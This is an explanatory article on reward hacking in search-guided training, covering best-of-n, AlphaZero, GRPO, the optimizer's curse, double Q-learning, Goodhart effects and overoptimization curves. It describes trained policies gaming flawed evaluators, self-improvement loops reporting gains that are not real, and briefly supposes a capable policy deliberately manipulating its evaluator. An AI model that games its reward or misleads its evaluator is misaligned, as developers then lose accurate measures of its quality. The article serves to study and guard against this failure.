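# Reward hacking in search-guided training: how an agent becomes confident in wrong answers

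## How search-guided training works and where it can go wrong

Search-guided training is a family of methods in which an AI system learns from the best of its own attempts. The system generates many candidate answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like the highest-scoring ones. Developers have used it to build programs that play chess and Go above human level and language models that solve competition mathematics. Game programs have combined a function that looks ahead with one that scores positions since a 1952 paper by Alan Turing (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked the same way. Later systems also train on the results of their searches.

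Search-guided training depends on accurate scores. If the scoring procedure rates certain bad answers too highly, search may find them and training may teach the agent to repeat them. This failure is called reward hacking. It occurs when the agent raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, without the intended improvement in the quality the score should measure.

### The loop on one mathematics problem

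A language model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by 2 or by 3. There are 300 multiples of 2 and 200 multiples of 3. Adding these counts the 100 multiples of both twice, so the correct answer is 400. Someone who forgets to subtract the overlap will answer 500.

The *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible replies. Suppose seven in ten of its replies end in 400 and three in ten end in 500. A *branch* is one candidate produced during search. Here it is a full worked solution, but in other systems it may be a partial line of reasoning or a sequence of moves. The *evaluator* scores each branch. It could be a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings), another language model acting as judge, a vote among the answers, or a program that compares the final number with an answer key. The *proxy score* is the score the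 evaluator assigns to a branch. *True quality* is what that score is meant to measure, in this case whether the answer is 400.

Now suppose the evaluator is a reward model that favours tidy solutions, and that the solutions ending in 500 look tidier because they don't deal with the overlap. The reward model gives them 0.9 and the correct solutions 0.8.

In one round of training, the policy generates four solutions and the evaluator scores each of them. A selection rule then keeps the solution with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n, with n equal to four. (Other rules keep several branches, or weight all of them by score.) Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the kept solution more probable. The next round starts from the adjusted policy, which generates a somewhat different set of solutions, and the process repeats for as many rounds as the developer's budget allows.

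### Search with and without training

A developer can also stop after the selection and show the user the winning answer, which leaves the policy unchanged. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes a limitation of this kind of search, which is that it plans from a single state and learns nothing that generalises to other positions. A mistake by the evaluator spoils only that answer, and switching the evaluator off removes the problem.

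Training a network on the results of a search can transfer much of the search's skill to the network, as an experiment with the board game Hex shows. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a general method called expert iteration, in which a slow search (the "expert") works out good moves and a fast neural network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate them. The search ran 10,000 simulated games for every move. The trained network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against it. When the network was then used to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. An evaluator's errors can also pass from the search to the network and on to the next search, and they would remain in the network after the search ended.

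A system may search heavily in training and hardly at all in use, or the reverse. For example, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained evaluators for Othello and 9×9 Go without any tree search. When they put these evaluators inside another program's search, that program became stronger. So if you know only that a product "uses search", you can't tell much about whether evaluator errors have reached its policy.

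### Three versions of the loop

**AlphaZero.** *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. A single neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, which is the policy, and an estimate of the game's result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), which serves as the evaluator.

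Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations through the tree of possible continuations. At every position *s* a simulation follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average evaluation found so far beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. The search visits moves that look good more often, but the last term shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the search also tries other moves.

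The visit counts then become the policy's training target. If 480 of the 800 simulations went through one move, its target probability is 0.6, whatever probability the network gave it before. This target is available as soon as the search ends and includes any errors the evaluator introduced. The evaluator's own target is the result of the finished game, which the rules decide, so training checks its estimates against real results a few dozen moves later, over tens of millions of games.

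The same idea carries over to written reasoning, where a move becomes a step in an argument. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, built for mathematics and science questions. Its evaluator is a process verifier, which scores intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The verifier learns to predict a value *v* that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the solution is complete and correct. If *m* steps will remain after the current one, a correct step adds (1 − v)/(m + 1). An incorrect step subtracts an amount given by the same formula, but *m* keeps its previous value because a wrong step brings the answer no closer. In a three-step solution, three correct steps raise the value to 1/3, 2/3 and then 1. If the second step is wrong, the value instead falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

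A step counts as correct if some continuation of it in the search tree reaches the known answer, so nobody has to label these steps by hand. But this method also introduces errors, because a false step gets full credit if the model later happens to reach the right answer from it.

In each round, the policy and the verifier produce a tree of partial solutions for every training question. The program discards unfinished branches, checks the remaining final answers against the known one (by matching text or by asking a language model), and trains the policy on the solutions that pass. The tree also supplies new training data for the verifier. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds on three base models, and all three improved in average accuracy across three benchmarks. But keeping only solutions with correct answers did not guarantee improvement even on MATH, a set of competition problems whose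 training portion supplied some of the questions. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct rose from 20.8% to 34.3% on MATH, while the other two models ended below where they started, one slightly and the other clearly.

**Group-based reinforcement learning.** This version does not use a search tree. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of complete answers to one question, and the algorithm compares their rewards. In the form described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more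 probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Developers often draw far more samples per question than in older methods because the training signal depends entirely on comparisons within the group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only 1 of the 16 earns the reward, its advantage is 3.9. If the evaluator accepted that one answer by mistake, the wrong answer is reinforced more than twice as strongly as each correct answer in the first group. If all 16 answers earn the reward, or none do, the group provides no training signal.

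DeepSeek used the method at scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of a selective American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To limit how fast the policy changed, DeepSeek capped the effect of any single update and added a small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference version of itself.

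### What counts as reward hacking

DeepSeek scored mathematics and programming answers by fixed rules instead of learned reward models, which it had found open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It had no such rules for general helpfulness, so it used a reward model. This led to reward hacking, with the reward rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek limited the damage by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

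*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If every stochastic policy is allowed, and proxies that merely rescale the true reward are excluded, this condition holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any practical evaluator is therefore hackable in principle, but a developer can infer very little from this about whether an agent will hack it in a particular training run.

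*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a test for whether reward hacking has occurred in a training run. The test uses a base policy, such as the model before optimization, for comparison. A score is a reasonable proxy only if it correlates with true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimizing that proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's cases, a few automated cars influence a stream of human traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Higher speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation no longer holds when speed is optimized, and commutes become longer than before.

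This strict test would not count a policy as hacking if its scores rose sharply while its accuracy stayed the same. The broader definition, which fits search-guided training better, does count it, because its scores rose through the evaluator's errors, with no gain in quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the mechanism as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that score well but are worse.

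If the model forgets the overlap in the counting problem because it reasons poorly, that is an ordinary error, and training will push against it if the evaluator gives the answer a low score. Lucky selection is a different problem. If the evaluator's scores vary randomly, a solution ending in 500 may happen to score highest of four. Its score overstates its quality, as winning scores tend to do, but a second scoring would probably be lower, and answers of that kind have no lasting advantage. Reward hacking requires a repeatable error in the evaluator, such as the bias towards tidiness, and a policy that moves towards answers that benefit from it. The policy doesn't need to intend to cheat. The evidence for hacking is that, across many questions, proxy scores are higher after optimization than before, while true quality is the same or lower.

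### The argument and its weak points

The worry about search-guided training comes down to four steps.

1. The evaluator misjudges some branches and scores them above their true quality.
2. Search picks these overrated branches more often than chance would.
3. Training makes the policy likelier to produce what search picked.
4. Nothing outside the loop corrects the error.

The policy therefore grows confident in wrong answers, putting more and more probability on them without becoming more accurate. In the counting problem, the policy answers 500 in 30% of its solutions. Best-of-four selects 500 whenever at least one of the four solutions contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Training on the selected solutions therefore pulls the policy from 30% towards 76%. Without an answer key to correct this, the next round starts from the higher probability.

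The conclusion depends on all four steps, and each can fail. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, makes no errors relative to the formal statement, so it doesn't overrate any proof. Search may also average out errors rather than select for them. Silver and colleagues noted that AlphaZero averages its evaluations of the positions searched after each move, so errors tend to cancel, whereas the alpha-beta search in older chess programs passes the largest errors up to the final choice of move. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that two-player games also limit the problem, because an overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the other a move earlier, so errors may alternate in sign. This would not help a language model working alone on a mathematics problem.

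Training may also fail to teach the network what the search found. Each update may be limited to a small change, or the network may not be able to imitate the search well. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari games in which a network performed much worse than the search it copied, even after training on 800,000 example moves.

The three systems differ most from the worrying case in the last step, where they all use an outside check, either the result of a game or a known answer. But such a check corrects only what it covers, and comparing final answers cannot distinguish a valid derivation of 400 from a fabricated one, so training will reinforce both.

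## Why the highest-scoring branch is usually overrated

Search picks overrated branches more often than chance would. In the counting problem, tidy wrong answers won because the evaluator consistently scored tidy solutions higher. But even when an evaluator has no such bias and is right on average, random error tends to make the winning branch overrated. For example, a language-model judge may give the same solution 7 out of 10 on one reading and 8 on the next, and a test of 16 questions will happen to suit some candidates better than others.

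An evaluator is unbiased if its scores for a branch, averaged over many scorings, equal the branch's true quality. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest unbiased estimate should still expect it to turn out worse than the estimate. The optimizer's curse is a form of selection bias and is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

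The proof is short. The highest of several scores is at least as high as the score of any particular branch. That remains true after averaging over the noise, so

E[max Sᵢ] ≥ max E[Sᵢ],

where Sᵢ is the score of branch i. The expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations.

A similar argument, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, deals with the chosen branch itself. Let b be the branch that is truly best and c the branch with the highest score, and write q for true quality. Branch c scores at least as high as b, and its quality is no higher than b's. Therefore

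S_c − q_c ≥ S_b − q_b.

The right-hand side averages zero because the evaluator is unbiased and b is the best branch regardless of the scores. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winner is overrated, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise sometimes puts another branch ahead of b. The proof doesn't require the noise to be normally distributed or the errors on different branches to be independent.

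### Three options worth nothing

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options whose true value is zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. The expected disappointment is proportional to the noise, so if the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be 8.5 points.

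For n options, the chance that all the estimates fall below z is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single estimate does. Numerical integration over this distribution gives the average of the highest estimate.

| Options | Expected disappointment | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is an approximation that explains why the growth is slow. The chance that one normal estimate exceeds a high level z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The highest of n estimates should lie near the level that only about one of them exceeds, where n · e^(−z²/2) = 1. Solving for z gives √(2 ln n). Searching a hundred times as many options, 1,000 instead of 10, therefore only about doubles the disappointment.

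The approximation is too high for small searches. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 when the correct figure is 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used it to estimate how much the best of nine useless prompts would appear to gain on a 100-question test. The formula gave 3.8 percentage points, while an empirical estimate had a median of 2.6.

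Expected disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good, at 0.85. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, with the same noise, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. With true values two units apart, the choice is correct 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21. The original 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to an error in their simulation and replaced the whole series, although the figure for equal options had been right. Real differences between options therefore protect against the curse less than the 2006 paper suggested.

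The disappointment is also smaller when the options share the same errors. Suppose two equally good options each receive a score that is equally likely to be too high or too low. At least one score is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if both scores always have the same error. In the second case, the winning score is right on average. If an evaluator adds the same amount to every answer's score on a question, the error doesn't change which answer wins.

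Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much the top score overstates accuracy when choosing among eight configurations of one language model with a budget of 64 test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight. Having eight times as many questions per configuration would by itself cut the noise by a factor of about 2.8. Much of the remaining difference comes from the luck all eight share when they answer the same questions.

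### How much of a lead is real

Branches usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. That part can be calculated exactly when quality and noise are both normally distributed. Let quality Q vary across branches around a mean μ, and let the score be S = Q + Z, where the noise Z averages zero and is independent of Q.

Suppose a developer predicts a branch's quality as μ + λ(S − μ), crediting it with a fraction λ of its lead over the average. The prediction error is Q − μ − λ(S − μ), and its covariance with the score is Var(Q) − λ[Var(Q) + Var(Z)]. This is zero when

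λ = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

Because jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, the prediction error with this λ averages zero at every score, including the very high ones that search looks for. So λ is the share of a score advantage that is real. The formula is called a shrinkage formula because it pulls each score towards the average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply it to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

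If quality has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 3, λ is one quarter and the scores have a standard deviation of 2. The best of 10 branches then scores about 3.1 above the average, of which 0.8 is real quality. The best of 1,000 scores about 6.5 above the average, of which 1.6 is real quality. Going from 10 branches to 1,000 therefore raises the overstatement from 2.3 to 4.9, but it also doubles the chosen branch's real lead over the average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows that the overstatement for n branches is (1 − λ) times the standard deviation of the scores times the expected maximum of n standard normal variables.

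Noise of this kind makes the chosen branch's score too high on average, but it doesn't make the branch itself worse as the search grows. If λ is above zero, more search yields better branches on average, with diminishing returns. If λ is zero, the choice is random and extra search doesn't help. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and they infer that another kind of error must have affected their own experiments, where true reward eventually fell.

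The result assumes that every score is equally noisy. When the noise varies, the search picks the branches with the noisiest scores too often. Arbuzov analyzes an auction in which ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, with errors whose standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the time and the least precise wins 20.5%. Among ten equally good solutions, the search would likewise favor those with the noisiest scores if the noise differed greatly between them.

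The variances must also come from branches competing on the same question. A judge could give high marks to every answer on easy questions and low marks to every answer on hard ones. Its scores would agree well with true quality across a benchmark but would be useless for choosing among four answers to one question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) argues that best-of-n depends on separating answers within a prompt, and that a judge can lack this ability even when its overall agreement is high.

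Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that improve their own instructions. In each generation, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small test. They also scored every version on 600 other questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the small test, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average version remained on the 600 questions, depending on the setting. In one run, the measured leads overstated the real ones by an average of 5.0 points. Shrinking them by an estimate of λ computed from the loop's own data brought their average to within 0.6 points of the real average.

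At the end of complete runs, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-question selection test than on unused questions. With a 256-question test, this bias was 1 to 5 points. A developer who looked only at the loop's own scores would have greatly overestimated the progress.

### When an agent learns from its own maxima

Best-of-n without training uses an inflated score only once, but some learning algorithms reuse it. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989, estimates Q(s,a), the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards

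r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1. That maximum is taken over noisy estimates, so it is too high on average. Training writes the excess into the estimate for the preceding action, and later updates carry it to the action before that. In reinforcement learning this is called maximization bias.

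*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a small decision problem in which the bias leads to a bad choice. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B, where the agent must choose among many actions whose rewards are normally distributed with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average.

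Suppose B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them once. The highest of the ten rewards is, on average, −0.1 + 1.54 = 1.44, so going left appears to be worth about 1.44. After 100 tries of each action, the noise in each action's average reward has fallen to 0.1, but the best-looking action still appears to be worth about 0.05. The agent would need to try every action roughly 240 times before the highest average is expected to fall below zero.

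Unbiased noise leads to a worse decision here because the agent compares the maximum of ten noisy estimates with a single exact value. The shrinkage result doesn't rule this out, since it concerns branches drawn from one population and scored with equal noise. Adding more losing actions at B makes the mistake more likely. The same problem can occur in self-improvement loops. Hu and Tang show that if every proposed rewrite is equally harmful, generating more of them raises the chance that one beats the current instruction by luck on a fresh test. When that happens, the loop adopts the harmful rewrite and reports a gain.

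Real rewards eventually correct Q-learning's estimates if the agent keeps trying every action, but this can take a very long time. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested the algorithm on roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, the algorithm's estimates for the value of each bet were between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates reduced them to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

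The value estimates can grow so much larger than the stakes because each bet returns the agent to the same table. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a constant overestimate of b per step adds up to b + 0.95b + 0.95²b + …, or 20b.

If an agent overestimated every value by the same amount, it would still prefer the same actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, observe that in practice the errors differ between states and actions, so learning spreads false information about which states are better. They also prove that the bias can arise without random rewards. When all actions are equally good, any inaccurate set of estimates that is right on average has a maximum that is too high, whatever caused the errors. In two Atari games where a deep Q-network's overestimates became extreme, its scores dropped as the overestimates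 began.

### Selecting with one estimate and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's remedy was to choose an action with one set of estimates and value it with another. His method, Double Q-learning, trains the two sets on separate experience. To update the first set, the agent uses it to pick the best-looking next action but takes that action's value from the second set. It updates the second set the same way, with the roles swapped. An action that looks good by luck in one set is probably not overrated in the other. In the small decision problem, whichever action the agent selects at B, an independent estimate values it at −0.1 on average, so going left no longer looks attractive.

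This procedure tends to underestimate the true maximum instead, because the second estimate is right on average about the chosen action, but that action isn't always the best one. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) compared the methods on randomly generated decision problems. Q-learning overestimated values by 33.15 on average, and double Q-learning underestimated them by 16.36. Both still produced acceptable policies despite these errors, because the problems had many near-optimal policies.

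Developers can apply the same idea to test sets. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) tested whether a prompt optimizer had overlooked better prompts than the ones it chose. Picking the best of 5 to 17 candidates on the test data and comparing it with the final prompt on the same data would exaggerate the candidate's advantage. The study therefore also picked the best candidate on one half of the test data and compared it with the final prompt on the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. With this correction, the overlooked candidates' advantage in accuracy was −0.001, which is practically zero.

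Neural networks make it harder to obtain two independent estimates. Double DQN, the 2016 method, used an older copy of the same network as its second estimator, and the two copies share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates on top of shared network layers, with each set learning from the other's values. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved play in 47, and raised the combined score by 31%.

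Making the estimators more independent did not keep improving results. With two entirely separate networks, overestimation fell much further and often became underestimation, but the combined score rose by only 23%. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again but substantially harmed play in the 11 games tested. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation doesn't necessarily mean better performance, because the same changes also affect how well the networks learn.

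### Correcting scores with a prior

A second set of scores requires more time or data. Smith and Winkler proposed a correction, described as "disciplined skepticism", that works on the original scores. Before seeing the scores, the decision maker writes down a prior (a probability distribution for the true values) and a description of how noisy the scores are. The decision maker then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given all the scores, and picks the option with the highest one.

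If the prior and the noise model are right, correcting the scores removes the disappointment on average. The corrected value is by definition the average true value among cases with the same scores, so choosing an option based on those scores adds no information that the correction hasn't already used. When quality and noise are normally distributed and the average quality is known, the correction is the shrinkage formula.

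Shrinkage can also change which branch is chosen. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. One branch scores 3 with a noise variance of 4, and another scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their corrected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the branch with the lower score has the higher expected quality. But when all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n keeps the same branch and training receives the same data. The developer only gets a more realistic estimate of how good that data is.

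The prior is hard to find. Ben-Haim asks of the required distributions, "where do you get these pdf's?" A wrong prior can leave most of the bias in place. If the noise variance is nine times the quality variance, only a tenth of a score advantage is real on average. A developer who assumes that half of it is real will expect five times the actual gain from the highest-scoring branch, however many branches the search examines.

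A prior can also go out of date as the policy changes. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on a one-sentence starting instruction for a question-classification task. Across all tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang therefore used a pilot run with a large evaluation set to estimate separate priors for the first generation and the later ones. Even so, over complete runs, the Bayesian acceptance rule did not beat keeping the best-scoring rewrite.

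Shrinkage also does not remove an error that recurs on every branch of the same kind. In the counting problem, the reward model gave tidy but wrong solutions 0.9 and correct ones 0.8. Pulling both scores halfway towards an average of 0.83 gives 0.865 and 0.815, so the wrong answer, 500, still scores higher.

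## When more search makes the answer worse

When the noise in every score follows the same normal distribution, a larger search still finds better branches on average, as the shrinkage formula implies. More search lowers true quality only if the evaluator makes rare but very large errors or consistently rewards a feature that bad branches have.

Suppose a developer repairs the reward model from the counting problem so that it gives 0.8 to solutions ending in 400 and 0.5 to those ending in 500. It still gives 0.95 to replies that skip the working and state some other wrong number with the words "verified twice". Of every hundred replies from the policy, 69 end in 400, 30 end in 500, and one is of this defective kind. Best-of-n returns a correct solution if none of the n replies is defective and at least one ends in 400, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

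| Replies searched (n) | Chance of a correct answer | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 85% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 8% | 0.94 |

A small search removes ordinary mistakes, which are common and score low, but a larger search also finds the rare reply that scores well because of the proxy's defect. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. Reading a sample of replies might not reveal the problem either. If 1% of replies benefit from the defect, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

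Very large errors can undo the benefit of search even when they affect good and bad branches equally. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied scores that equal true quality plus an independent error. They found that the effect of stricter selection depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, the score loses its correlation with quality among the top candidates, but extremely slowly. If quality has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average quality of the selected branches rises and then levels off. An exponential distribution has the same shape above any threshold, so beyond a certain score, raising the threshold selects the same mix of good and bad branches. If the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are much more common, stricter selection eventually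 lowers average quality, because an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error, regardless of the branch's quality.

Independent errors can do only limited damage, though. A better branch is always at least as likely to score highest as a worse one, so best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random pick. A fall from 69% to 8% requires errors that favour wrong answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited if extreme errors are more common at some levels of quality than at others, even when the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level.

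### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

A regressional effect occurs because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. This is the optimizer's curse again, and no choice of measure avoids it entirely.

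In an extremal effect, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better, and then give high scores to answers so long that the extra length adds nothing. The model may have learned a simplified rule that works only for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change at the extremes. The "verified twice" replies are also an extremal problem, because they are too rare to affect the correlation in ordinary samples but make up most of the winners of a large search.

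A causal effect occurs when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can change pupils' marks without teaching them anything. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the policy has already written, so it doesn't intervene in this sense. Training does intervene, because it can make the policy produce more of a feature that used to accompany good answers.

Adversarial effects need a second agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras to collect the reward. In search-guided training, the policy could be that second agent if it were capable enough to manipulate the evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

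### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a language model against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Optimization past the gold score's peak, which raises the proxy score but lowers true quality, is called overoptimization.

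They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n, this has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner among n answers, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

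The best of 1,000 answers is therefore at a KL divergence of about 6, and the best of 60,000 at about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these two curves to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how fast the evaluator's errors erode that improvement. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. By the same calculation, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

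A small change in β greatly changes how many answers it takes to reach the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. If a better evaluator halves β, the peak moves to d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, which is more than any developer would sample. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger values of d than sampling can, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

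Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on a search of up to 60,000. It predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a fit made after the fact would be, but all of the evidence comes from one family of models and one synthetic judge.

Larger proxies had a lower β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

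In these experiments, a penalty on KL divergence, like the one DeepSeek later used, acted as early stopping would. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

They attributed the shortfall in α mainly to regressional effects and β mainly to extremal ones. They also calculated that if a developer collected fresh labels and retrained the reward model k times along the way, the final score would rise by βd·log k, assuming α and β stayed constant. Retraining would therefore undo some of the loss from extremal effects but none of the loss from regressional ones.

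Wang and colleagues report later theoretical work in which answer quality inevitably rises and then falls with more search, for a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This can't be true for every evaluator, since an exact checker never prefers a wrong answer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) extends the measurements to evaluators that are language models. The peak gold score rose with the size of both the policy and the judge. But the fit used six coefficients for 16 configurations, with no repeated runs, so it doesn't establish a general law.

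### How far the data allows a search to go

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

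√min(log M, K).

Their explanation assumes that true quality is normally distributed across answers, with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log n. With the divergence limited to K, choosing this way therefore gains about σ√(2K), even with a perfect evaluator. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can do better, because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K).

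The amount of training data separately limits the policy's gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the model they give no information about any others, so the expected value of each remaining answer is just the average. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a particular question, the policy can at best pick the top one of the roughly 2pM relevant answers it has data on. Its gain is then at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

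A policy can come close to this limit. Suppose the developer compares every pair among √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and gives the full ranking. Picking the highest-ranked relevant answer then achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit when the numbers are large. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels are noisy, but the policy needs more comparisons to reach that rate.

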